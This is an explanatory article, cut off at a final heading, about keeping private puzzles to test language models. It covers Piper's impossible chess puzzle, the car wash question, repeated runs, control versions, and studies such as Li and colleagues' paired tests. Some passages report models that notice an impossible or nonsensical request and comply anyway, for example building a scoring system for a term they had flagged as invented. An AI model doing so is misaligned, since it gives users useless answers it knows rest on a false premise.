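# Testing language models with private, hand-made puzzles, and why such tests go out of date

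## What a hand-made puzzle test is and why people keep one

A hand-made puzzle test is one or a few questions that a person has invented or adapted to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is separate from formal benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule that companies and researchers use for the same purpose. People who keep such a test give it to each new model when it comes out and compare the response with earlier models' answers. Many keep their questions secret.

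The journalist Kelsey Piper kept her hand-made test secret until April 2025. She would give a model a complicated chess position from the middle of a game with the words "mate in one", the usual caption for a puzzle in which a single move gives checkmate. Her position had no such move, and the right response was to say so. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* reproduced much of the thread in which she explained why models found this so hard. Their training text is full of chess puzzles, and every one labelled "mate in one" has a solution. A model that has learned this pattern starts with a bias towards finding a solution, and it can easily produce a plausible-looking move.

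Piper called it a test of complex reasoning and of hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things with confidence. Sutton (2025), in *Question the Premise*, quotes her as saying, "An AI that can't question its premises will always be limited." She thought an AI that doubles down on its own wrong answers would always be limited too. The first model to pass was o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had just released. It worked on the position for 7 minutes and 55 seconds, longer than she had seen it spend on anything, which impressed her because every extra minute was another chance to hallucinate a checkmate. Now that a model had passed, she could tell people what the test had been, so she published it.

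After Piper's puzzle became public, other people found ways to get models that had failed it to solve it. Claude 3.7 solved it when the prompt included a link to a blog post about an LSD trip, and Gemini solved it when someone added "loosen rigid prior" to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. These are anecdotes, but neither addition contains any chess, which suggests that the models could read the board well enough and that the expectation of a solution had stopped them. "Loosen rigid prior" is also close to a hint, so a model that passes with it has passed an easier test than Piper's.

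Since then, the best-known puzzle of this kind has been one that spread from a Mastodon post in February 2026: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away", followed by "Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car must be at the car wash (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*).

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes its answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, uses this process to explain the car wash failures in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*. He says that models predict the next token and can get a question wrong if they have not seen that kind of question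 before.

The same prompt can produce different answers because the software picks each token by a random draw. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model answering the car wash question in one word gives "walk" a probability of 0.7 and "drive" 0.3. A setting called temperature, T, changes how likely each answer is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and the model answers "drive" in about three runs out of ten. At T = 0.5 the probability of "drive" falls to 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.16. As T approaches zero, the model almost always answers "walk". In a longer answer, an early draw can change all the text that follows.

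So a tester who asks once and sees "drive" has learned little. The pass rate, the share of repeated, independent runs of the same puzzle that a model answers correctly, is more useful. In *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, felix089 repeated the question ten times per model, and fewer than half of the models that had passed on a single run passed consistently.

Many models now write a lot of text, called the chain of thought, while working towards an answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that has written out an intermediate step can build on it or detect an error in it. OpenAI says in its safety documentation for o3 and o4-mini that it trains these models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Roughly, the model makes many attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well. Companies often hide the chain of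 thought from users or show only a summary of it.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much chain of thought a model may write or tends to write. The model that passed Piper's test was o4-mini (high), and "high" refers to this setting. The page *o4-mini (high)* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as o4-mini run "with high reasoning effort". The same model might have failed Piper's test at a lower setting. Hay similarly reports that failures on the car wash question typically came from smaller models or from models with "thinking" switched off.

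Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist in the same article, explains that correcting a model in conversation does not change the underlying model. To do that, the developer has to train it again. She discusses a video in which a man describes an upside-down cup to several chatbots as having a sealed top and an open bottom. The chatbots said it was impossible to drink from, and ChatGPT still said so after he showed it a photograph.

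Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its developer added nothing to its main training data. A puzzle that first appeared after the cutoff cannot be in that data, though a model with web search may still find it. Contamination means that a test's questions or answers are in what a model was trained on, so a correct answer may come more from memory than from reasoning.

A puzzle that has never leaked can still become saturated, meaning that most models score near the top and the test no longer separates them. This happens to formal benchmarks too. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers turned to robustness tests as models began to saturate the older accuracy tests.

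### The case for a test of one's own

People most often say they keep a private test because they distrust published scores. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, writes in *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, that many benchmarks are public along with their answer keys, and that some models end up being trained on them, either by accident or because someone wanted a high score. Benchmark makers worry about this too. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* is a set of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Like Piper, Epoch AI is secretive about its test, and it won't say which game it used because that would make it easier to prepare for the test specifically.

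Mollick also complains that it is often unclear what a benchmark measures, which would be a problem even if nobody cheated. He takes two questions from MMLU-Pro, a popular multiple-choice test, one about the average cranial capacity of *Homo erectus* and one about the title of a 1979 live album by Cheap Trick, and says he has no idea what he would learn from a right answer to either. Nor does anyone know whether going from 84% to 85% is as hard as going from 40% to 41%. He still thinks that benchmarks, taken together, track some real underlying ability. But the few robust ones cover mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, so someone who wants to compare models on writing or business advice has very little to rely on.

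Programmers make the same complaint, even though the benchmarks serve them best. In April 2025 Edward Yang, a software engineer who blogs as ezyang, discussed Google's reported scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*. Two of the three coding tests drew on programming contests and teaching exercises, and the third on bug fixes to existing software, but he wanted to know how well a model would do on his own work. Whenever a leading model fails at something in his day that he thought it should manage, he considers adding that task to a collection. This keeps the tasks at about the right difficulty, and the failed attempt helps him write the check that later models must pass. When a new model appears, he can run the collection for a few dollars and decide whether to switch.

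Yang built on an earlier collection by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024), who published nearly 100 tests from his own conversations with chatbots in *My benchmark for large language models*. Most of them run the code that a model writes and check what it does. One test has the model write a C program that draws an American flag, runs the program, has a second model identify the country from the picture, and searches the reply for "United States" or "USA". Carlini refused to coax the models with elaborate prompts because he would not bother to do so in real use. He called his collection "a benchmark for me", and both men's collections have the same motive as a single private puzzle, although they are technically small benchmarks with fixed questions and automatic scoring.

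People also keep a test because reusing a familiar question makes changes between models easy to see. Mollick asks every image and video model for an otter on a plane, and the programmer Simon Willison asks every model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. Mayne, in *Personal AI Evaluation Methods for Real-World Quality*, tests each new model with common-sense questions, searches in long documents and puzzles of his own, because he doubts that one number can sum up a system with so many uses.

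A fixed test can also correct its keeper's impressions. *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess*, a post from April 2025, reports one game against each of the major models. After o3 and o4-mini-high played catastrophically in some casual games, the writer expected newer models to be worse at chess. In the recorded games the newer models mostly did better, and o4-mini played the strongest moves until it lost track of the game after move 15. The writer guesses that the casual games went badly because the prompt asked the models to play "blindfolded". One game per model is weak evidence for a ranking, but it was enough to cast doubt on the writer's belief, which was based on games with a different prompt.

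### What the keepers disagree about

Piper's test would have been worthless if a model had memorised the answer, but Carlini says he does not care whether a model reasoned its way to a correct answer or remembered it from someone who had asked the same thing before. Yang would like people to publish their personal benchmarks, partly so that developers can find and fix their models' weaknesses, whereas someone who keeps a puzzle secret is trying to prevent developers from using it that way.

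They disagree because they want to find out different things. Carlini and Yang want to know whether a model will do a job, and doing it from memory still counts. Piper wanted to know whether a model would question a false premise, which she could learn only from a position whose trick the model had not already seen. Anyone who starts a private test has to decide which sort it is, because that determines how much secrecy matters.

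Danilevsky accepts that people can invent new questions that trip up a model, but she doubts the point of doing so, since people can be tricked the same way. Her objection has some force against unclear questions, because a wrong answer shows little except that the question was unclear. It is weaker against Piper's chess position, which has a right answer that anyone who knows the rules can check.

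Mollick also concedes that testing by feel is idiosyncratic, and that it is unfair between models unless the tester is rigorous, because the answers differ every time. He once asked several models to rate a dubious business idea, guacamole delivery by drone, from 1 to 10, and put the question to each model ten times. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely between models. Grok rated the idea highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower scores. Without the repeats, he could not have told consistent differences between the models from chance. He considers informal tests good enough for an individual choosing a chatbot. For an organisation, he recommends something closer to OpenAI's GDPval study, in which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience devised tasks that take several hours each, and other experts graded the results blind, spending more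 than an hour on each question.

### The life of a puzzle

Someone invents a puzzle, often after watching a model make a mistake, and keeps it private. New models fail it for a while. Eventually a model passes or the puzzle becomes public, and its creator stops using it.

The car wash question was never private. Danilevsky says it no longer works because it has been on Reddit and has "been learned," but the article gives no test results to support this. Wu and colleagues, writing in July 2026, still quote answers from Gemini and DeepSeek that recommend walking.

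Puzzles that stay private tend to go out of date because the models improve. A reader of Yang's post listed a few examples. No chatbot he tried could make 24 out of the numbers 5, 5, 5 and 1 until OpenAI's o1 (the answer is 5 × (5 − 1/5)), and none could solve a sudoku from a photograph until Claude 3.7. Yang does not mind when this happens, since it means the models have become better at things he needs, and he can sometimes make a task harder by leaving information out of the prompt. Mollick's otters on planes also became too easy, so he now asks for 1960s documentary footage of a band's last concert "before the incident with the swarm of otters".

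## Writing a puzzle and its control version

Suppose someone types this to a chatbot: "I want a copy made of my only front-door key. The locksmith next door closes in an hour. My sister has the key until tonight. Should I go now or tomorrow?" The right answer is tomorrow, because a locksmith needs the key to copy it, and the sister will not bring it back until the shop has shut. This invented example, the key puzzle, works like the car wash question. An obvious cue, here the closing time, suggests one answer, but a condition the user never states makes the other one right.

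### Kinds of puzzle

Puzzles with an unstated condition are easy to invent because everyday errands are full of such conditions. Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, collected 100 questions that should be trivial for people, five for each of 20 kinds of trap. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and its owner asks whether to walk or sail there. In another, the internet connection is down and the user wonders whether to google the troubleshooting steps or phone the provider. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40% on questions like the boat one, the joint lowest score of any category. (Tang describes ten runs per question, but the totals, such as 241 correct out of 300, imply three. Each model's score for a category therefore rests on about 15 answers.)

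A puzzle like this tests whether a model applies something it already knows. Wu and colleagues built SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that cannot work as stated, and found many responses in which a model noticed the problem and went along with the request anyway. They took such cases from four models and asked about the same facts without the original task. Each model got more than 90% right.

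In a false-premise puzzle, the user asks for something impossible, as Piper did with her chess position. An example using an object from SaliTrap is: "My slotted spoon holds 15 ml. How many trips will I need to carry two litres of water across the kitchen?" Division gives 134 trips, but the water would run out through the slots. A model passes if it rejects the question. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, studied a milder form, ordinary factual questions that assume something false. They worded each claim at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Models with reasoning switched on failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims overall, and 37–70% at the most insistent level.

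A third kind sets up an invented world with its own rules. Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, used a football penalty shoot-out in which, under one set of rules, a team earns a point each time it misses the net. If Team A hits the net four times out of five and Team B hits it twice, Team B wins by three points to one. The counting is so simple that a wrong answer suggests the model has reverted to the normal rules of football. *Code over Words* (2026) similarly uses the video game Baba Is You, where the player can rewrite the rules, and reports that larger models can do worse than smaller ones when they have to accept a rule such as "Lava is Safe". The shoot-out is already too easy for some models, however. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, got every match right under all seven sets of rules without worked examples.

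Search puzzles test models that can browse the web. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark with 300 verified questions, required each answer to be hard to find by direct search but easy to check once found. Some of its questions give several independent clues that only one answer satisfies, and others make the model find one fact in order to look for the next. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) quotes an example from another benchmark that describes a literary work from before 2023 whose author's parent was the first professor of some field in their country and whose protagonist comes from a particular place. The answer is "Rebecca". Such a puzzle tests whether a model keeps checking until every clue fits. In 30 of the 63 cases that *From Crawled to Published* examined, the model settled on a candidate that fitted only some of the clues, and it could cite a source each time.

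### Checking the answer key

The simplest check is to try to defend the other answer. In the key puzzle, the sister might come home early. If the user is writing at six and the shop shuts at seven, "tonight" could mean half past six. Some locksmiths can make a key from the lock itself, and "tomorrow" is bad advice if the shop is closed tomorrow. The word "only" already rules out a spare key that the user could copy, and changing "until tonight" to "until ten tonight" would rule out half past six. Closing every gap would make the puzzle long and legalistic and give the catch away. But the tester should decide beforehand how to mark a reply such as "now, and ask your sister to meet you there", which shows that the model has noticed the catch.

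It also helps to check whether a model could answer satisfactorily without dealing with the catch, a fault Wu and colleagues call a "sub-task escape". If the key puzzle also asked what two copies would cost at £6 each, a model could answer £12 and never mention the sister.

An ambiguous puzzle can rank a worse model above a better one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tried their puzzles on people before using them to compare models. They dropped one that depended on a jewellery store not replacing watch batteries, because many jewellery stores do replace them. An answer that took this into account would have been marked wrong, and one based on a cruder idea of what jewellers do would have been marked right. They also dropped a question about whether household bleach can be used in a swimming pool, which it can, and one about passport appointments at post offices,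 because the rules are not common knowledge.

The same researchers misjudged one of their own questions. In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, they asked models where to take a damaged tyre and varied the description of a nearby business in steps, from a convenience store to a gas station with a car care centre. The models increasingly favoured the business as it sounded more suited to cars, and the paper reported this as a failure. In the revised version, the researchers point out that such a gas station may well repair tyres, and they draw no conclusion from the test.

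The usual problem with search puzzles is a second answer that the writer never found. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) rechecked questions from BrowseComp, an earlier benchmark of this type, and found that one required finding a book whose author later returned to acting, but the book's author and the actor were different people with the same name. Other questions had several valid answers. The writer of a search puzzle starts from the answer and works backwards to the clues, so it's easy to miss another answer that fits them.

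A tester who uses false-premise puzzles has to decide whether a model gets partial credit for noticing the problem but answering anyway. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench is a set of 100 nonsense questions in professional language, with results hosted on Arena, a site that compares AI models. Its graders give the lowest mark to a response that treats the nonsense as valid. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, an independent critique, used text patterns to search 3,242 responses with that mark and found that about 6% explicitly identified the problem. One, from Gemini 2.0 Flash, noted that "Fiduciary Intensity" is not a standard legal term and then built a scoring system for it. The critique concedes that a low mark is defensible, because the user still ends up with a useless scoring system. But a tester who wants to know whether the model noticed the problem should record that separately from whether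 it answered as if the question were valid.

After these checks, the puzzle should go to several people who have not seen it and do not know there is a catch. Tang did not do this, and on three of the 100 questions, no model gave a correct answer in any run. All eight models may share a blind spot, or the answer key may be wrong, and only human answers could settle which. Writers are poor judges of what others will find obvious, since even on the car wash question only 71.5% of people chose to drive.

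Li and colleagues collected five ratings for each version of a puzzle and kept it only if at least four agreed with the intended answer. With so few ratings, a version that split people evenly would still pass 6 times in 32, or about 19% of the time. Requiring the same agreement from different people on a second version cuts that to about 3.5%.

### Why one puzzle is not enough

A model may answer "drive" to the car wash question because it has noticed that the car must be there, or because it tends to pick whichever option seems safer or more thorough. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.6 20 times under one set of instructions and checked separately whether each response mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. Six responses recommended driving and seven mentioned this requirement, but only two did both. Requiring the reason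 as well as the right answer would therefore have lowered the score from 30% to 10%.

A control version separates the two explanations without relying on the model's stated reasons. It is the same puzzle with one fact changed so that the catch no longer applies and the right answer flips. For the key puzzle, changing "has the key" to "has the car" is enough: "I want a copy made of my only front-door key. The locksmith next door closes in an hour. My sister has the car until tonight. Should I go now or tomorrow?" The user has the key in this version, and nobody needs a car to go next door, so the right answer is to go now. A model that was reasoning about the key will change its answer, while one that recommends waiting whenever something is missing will answer "tomorrow" to both.

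In a made-up example, two models each get ten runs on the original puzzle and ten on the control. Model A answers "tomorrow" ten times on the original and nine times on the control. Model B gives that answer eight times on the original and once on the control. A scores higher on the original, 100% to 80%, but it hardly distinguishes between the two versions, while B usually does.

Li and colleagues measure this with two proportions. pA is the share of runs in which the model picks the answer that the hidden condition requires, such as "tomorrow", while the condition is active. pR is the share in which it picks that same answer after the condition has gone. Their selectivity score is the difference:

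S = pA − pR

Model A has a selectivity of 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1, and Model B has 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and so does one that answers by coin toss.

The balanced score is the average of the pass rates on the two versions. The pass rate on the control is 1 − pR, so the average is (pA + 1 − pR)/2, which equals (1 + S)/2. Model A gets 0.55 and Model B gets 0.85. A model that always gives the same answer gets 0.5.

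The change has to be small for the comparison to work. In an early control for the car wash question, Li and colleagues had the user collect a gift card from the car wash for a friend's birthday. This removed the need for the car, but it also added a new errand and a new person, and a model might respond to either. Their later rules allowed only one relevant fact to change and the length to differ by at most two words. Swapping "key" for "car" meets both rules.

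The control also needs to be tested on people. Raters found Li and colleagues' controls less natural than the originals, scoring them at about 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.0 to 4.2. A remark about the sister's car is a little odd when the locksmith is next door, and a reader may look for a reason for it.

A sibling puzzle keeps the structure and difficulty of the original but changes the wording and details. It helps to show whether a model has learned the original.

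### What Li and colleagues found

Li and colleagues began with the car wash question and seven open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download and run them. They did not ask the models to write an answer. They put "Final:" where the answer would go and read off the probabilities that the model gave to "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The decision score is

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

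so a positive score means that the model prefers walking. A score of 2.2 corresponds to odds of about nine to one, and 13.8 to about a million to one. Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores between those two values. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six, with an average of −2.4.

They then varied the distance over 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk a short distance and drive a long one. A model that understood the car wash question would prefer driving at every distance, so its line on a graph would stay below zero. But every model's preference for walking to the car wash faded gradually with distance, much as it did for the coffee shop. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. The six models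 that got the original question wrong switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

Needing the car moved each model's car wash scores towards driving, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 points compared with the coffee shop, but the models still treated distance as relevant, including the one that got the question right. That model, GPT-OSS-120B, moved by 2.5 points, about the same as two models that failed. It answered correctly because its preference for walking to the coffee shop was only 0.9 at 10 metres, against 4.6 and 6.1 for the other two. When the errand was a new tyre instead of a wash, it preferred to walk at 10 metres, so anyone who had tried only the car wash question would have thought that it understood the problem.

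This method doesn't let a model write a chain of thought, so the results show its immediate leaning. A model that works through the question first may do better. The first version of the paper stressed that the distance affected the models 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal of washing the car. The revision shows that this ratio depends heavily on how the researchers altered the sentence, falling as low as 0.5, and treats it only as a rough ranking.

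**The 500-prompt test.** To find out whether other hidden conditions cause the same trouble, the researchers wrote 500 prompts and ran each one ten times on 14 models. The prompts included 142 with an active hidden condition, 141 looser rewrites without it, and variants with stronger cues or more explicit hints. They sorted the conditions into five families:

| Hidden condition | Example | Average accuracy |
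|---|---|---|
| Presence: the object must be there | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure: a step or time window | The store is already closed | 81.7% |
| Scope: the business doesn't offer the service | Tyre repair at a gas station | 83.9% |
| Capability: the method can't do the job | Carrying a sofa on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity: something needed has failed | Driving on a flat tyre | 93.3% |

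The key puzzle depends mainly on presence, the hardest family, and partly on timing. Scores on presence ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a puzzle of this kind could still separate these models when one about sofas could not. The ordering is more reliable than the exact figures. The model that graded the responses could see the hidden condition, and the revised paper uses this test only for breadth.

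For their main comparison, Li and colleagues built a stricter set of 100 pairs called CORE-100. Claude drafted the texts, and people decided which ones to keep. There were 22 trained annotators, none of whom wrote the paper. In each of three rounds, 20 of them rated scenarios without seeing the answer key, the models' answers or one another's ratings, and nobody saw two versions of the same scenario within a round. At least four of the five raters had to prefer the intended answer in both the original and the control. Two more people then compared each pair side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

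Of 141 candidate puzzles, 100 survived and 17 failed in the last round. The researchers excluded the other 24 because 15 had failed again after the one rewrite allowed, six had a condition that was open to dispute, and three rested on premises that could not be repaired. Even careful researchers with a language model to help them lost nearly a third of their puzzles, which suggests that someone with one private puzzle should expect to rewrite it.

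They ran ten models seven times on each prompt in July 2026. This table shows the results, with selectivity and the balanced score calculated before rounding:

| | pA (original) | pR (control) | Selectivity S | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Human raters | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
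| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

Claude Opus 4.6 got every original right in every run, so it ranks first on the ordinary score. On the controls, it still chose the cautious answer 18% of the time. Its selectivity is therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its balanced score is (1 + 0.82)/2 = 0.91, which ranks fourth. Its usual answer was correct for both versions of 81 pairs, and in the other 19 it applied the condition to the control, which had none. GPT-5.4 falls from seventh on the ordinary score to ninth on the balanced score.

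Only DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the raters. The comparison favors the raters, because the researchers used those same ratings to choose the 100 pairs and dropped pairs on which the raters disagreed. A new group of raters would probably score a little lower.

The models again did worst on the presence family. In the original versions of its 16 pairs, they chose the required answer 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more in every other family. GPT-5.4 chose it 47% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did. When someone wanted new tyres put on a car at a shop across the street, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Caution on the controls was about equally common in every family, at 19–28%.

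Paired scores can also help show whether a prompt makes a model better at spotting the hidden condition. Jo raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the car wash question from 0% to 100% by adding instructions and background details, but tested only that question, so the result can't show whether the model had become better at spotting the condition or just more likely to recommend driving. The first version of Li and colleagues' paper likewise reported that models did better when told to list the conditions necessary for the goal before answering. When the researchers later split Llama 4 Scout's scores by type of prompt, they found that the whole improvement came from prompts without a hidden condition. On prompts with one, which the instruction was supposed to help with, the share that the model got right in all ten runs fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

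They then tried three such instructions on four models, using the 100 pairs. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a gain in selectivity that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, a small gain of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1. A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then behaved as if the condition always applied, so its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. A tester without a control would have missed this, because the model did about as well as before on the originals.

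Automatic graders can make the same mistake. The researchers had GPT-5.4 grade responses using notes that described the hidden condition in the original puzzle, and it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the controls as wrong. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no errors on the 480 responses tested. For the key puzzle, the grading prompt for the "car" version should therefore never include a note about the missing key.

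The test is limited because all the texts are in English, the raters are a small trained group, and some of them saw revised versions of scenarios they had already rated. The models had to choose between two options, but a person asking for advice would usually get a longer, more qualified reply. Some models may also have seen the car wash question in training, which would raise their scores on the originals. The control partly offsets this, because a model that had only memorised "drive" would get the control wrong.

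The ten models are also versions from July 2026, and nobody seems to have published paired scores for later ones. Wu and colleagues tested two models one version newer than those in the table. On SaliTrap, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the impossible request 54.8% of the time, up from 44.5% for Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, up from 41.2% for GPT-5.4. These scores look far worse than those for the 100 pairs, but Wu and colleagues selected their items because a strong model had failed them. SaliTrap also has no sensible requests as controls, so the newer models may be better at spotting impossible requests or may just object more often.

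### Controls for the other kinds of puzzle

BullshitBench also lacks control questions. All 100 of its questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Detection rates ranged from 2% to 91% across the 88 model configurations that Arena lists, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the top. The control for a false-premise puzzle is a similar question whose premise is true. For the slotted spoon puzzle, the tester could replace "slotted spoon" with "ladle", which would make 134 trips the right answer. For Piper's test, the control would be a similar chess position that does have a mate in one.

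Sathyanathan and colleagues tested true claims as well as false ones. When they switched on reasoning in Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, its accuracy on false claims rose from 54.7% to 67.2%, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 76.8% to 69.8%. Part of the apparent gain came from the model disagreeing more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, from 71.6% to 73.2% on false claims and from 70.4% to 82.8% on true ones, which is better evidence that reasoning helped. Most of these true and false claims are not matched word for word, so the comparison is looser than one between a puzzle and its control.

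The control for a puzzle set in an invented world is the same task under normal rules. In Albright and colleagues' shoot-out, Google's Gemma 2 27B picked the right winner in 81% of matches under normal scoring and 48% when misses earned the points. The 81% shows that it could usually count the goals, so most of the drop must come from the changed rule. If both teams hit the net equally often, they also miss equally often, and the match is a draw under either rule. With five random shots each, that happens in about a quarter of matches. Because a draw cannot show which rule the model used, a single puzzle should use a match with a clear winner.

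To make a second version of a search puzzle, the tester can find a candidate that fits every clue but one, then change that clue so that this candidate becomes the answer. A model that stops at the first plausible candidate may give the same answer to both versions.

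## Running the puzzle: repeats, settings and scoring

A tester who has a puzzle and its control version needs to put both to every model in the same way, and to keep a record good enough to repeat the test when the next model comes out. This procedure takes about half an hour per model by hand:

1. Write the scoring rule before seeing any answers.
2. Save the exact wording in a file and paste it in every time.
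3. Record the date, the model's full version name, and whether you are using a chat app or direct access (an API, which lets a program send text straight to the model).
4. Record the reasoning effort and any tools the model can use. Leave other settings at their defaults.
5. Turn off web search and memory.
6. Start a new conversation for every run.
7. Do at least ten runs and keep every answer, including any that stop halfway.
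8. Do the same with the control version.

For the key puzzle, a reply could pass if it recommends going tomorrow, fail if it recommends going now without the key, and go into a third group if it only asks a question. The scoring rule also has to cover replies that contradict themselves. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* quotes an answer to the car wash question that opens with "Short answer: Walk" and ends by telling the user to drive. That answer fails if the first recommendation counts and passes if the last one does. A tester who decides which one counts after reading the answers may unintentionally favour a model.

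Small additions to the wording can act as hints. One commenter on Hacker News, a technology discussion site, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 always solved the car wash question when first told that it was being tested for intelligence. Another asked Google's search AI about "some question about a car wash" that most models get wrong, and the AI named the test, explained the catch and gave the right answer. That is a good reason to turn off web search when running the puzzle.

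A new conversation matters because the model's input includes everything earlier in it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed the car wash question, Jo asked it, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" With no other instructions, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. Another run in the same conversation would have included that question as a hint. Memory can also carry material between conversations. One Hacker News commenter complained that ChatGPT had brought an interest in systems design into a recipe for garlic chicken.

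The date matters because a company can change its service without changing the model's name. Jo ran one set of trials six days after the others and could not rule out such a change. Temperature is harder to control than it used to be. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave it out of their requests, and Jo notes that setting it for Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns off the model's extended thinking. A tester who sets the temperature to make two models comparable may therefore turn off extended thinking in one of them.

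### Opper's car wash test

In February 2026 Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models through one gateway, asked 53 models the car wash question. According to Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, the models had no system prompt and ran at their default settings. Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a field with its reasoning. Opper asked every model once, then ten more times with no memory between runs.

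| Score in the ten runs | Models | Of these, passed the earlier single run |
|---|---|---|
| 10/10 | 5 | 5 |
| 7/10 or 8/10 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/10 to 6/10 | 12 | 2 |
| 0/10 | 33 | 1 |

Eleven models passed the single run, but only five of them passed all ten repeats. Perplexity's Sonar passed the single run and then failed every repeat. It had originally recommended driving because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. In the repeats it made the same argument but concluded that the user should walk. GLM-4.7 failed the single run but passed six of the ten repeats. In all, ten of the 42 models that failed the single run passed at least one repeat.

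In Opper's later, undated poll, *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models answered "walk", including GLM-5, which had scored 8/10 in February. A model that passes 80% of the time fails one run in five, so GLM-5 may not have got any worse.

Opper has a commercial interest in these results. The article warns businesses about unreliable models and then recommends Opper's own tools for giving models more context. But Opper published every answer, so anyone can check the counts. The forced choice and the default settings are a bigger problem because they affected the scores.

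The forced choice stopped a model from asking where the car was or giving a qualified answer. Claude Opus 4.1 chose "walk" all ten times, but in one of the raw answers Opper published, it recommended walking for a first trip to look around or pay, and said "you'll need to drive it there anyway for the actual washing". A tester might have scored the same advice differently in an ordinary reply.

The way an answer is obtained also affects the result. GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" in only one of Opper's ten runs, yet it was the only model that got the question right when Li and colleagues used the models' probabilities instead. Their version put the car wash 100 metres away rather than 50, but the model still preferred driving when the distance was 10 metres.

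The default settings make the apparent decline from GPT-5, which scored 7/10, to the newer GPT-5.2, which scored 0/10, particularly misleading. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* gives GPT-5's default reasoning effort as medium, while OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives the newer model's default as "none". Opper was therefore comparing a model that wrote a chain of thought with one that didn't. In the same test, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 scored 8/10 and the other version scored 0/10, which suggests how much reasoning can affect the result.

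For comparison, Opper also had 10,000 people answer the question through Rapidata, a company that places short tasks in consumer apps. Given the same two options, 71.5% chose to drive. With that many people, the margin of error from chance is less than one percentage point.

The way Rapidata finds people is a more serious limitation. It recruits app users, who can choose to do a task instead of watching an advertisement. VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days* says that a task takes a few seconds and gives Candy Crush and Duolingo as examples of the apps. Rapidata vets people and mixes in questions with known answers, but someone who wants to get back to a game has little reason to think hard about the car wash question. The 71.5% measures quick answers from app users, and people who took the question seriously might do better.

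Wunderlich writes that GPT-5, at 7/10, was about as reliable as the average person. But each person answered only once, so the human score of 71.5% is the share of people who chose to drive, and doesn't measure how often one person would change their mind. He also writes that people did better than 48 of the 53 models, but seven models scored above 71.5%, which leaves 46.

### What ten runs can show

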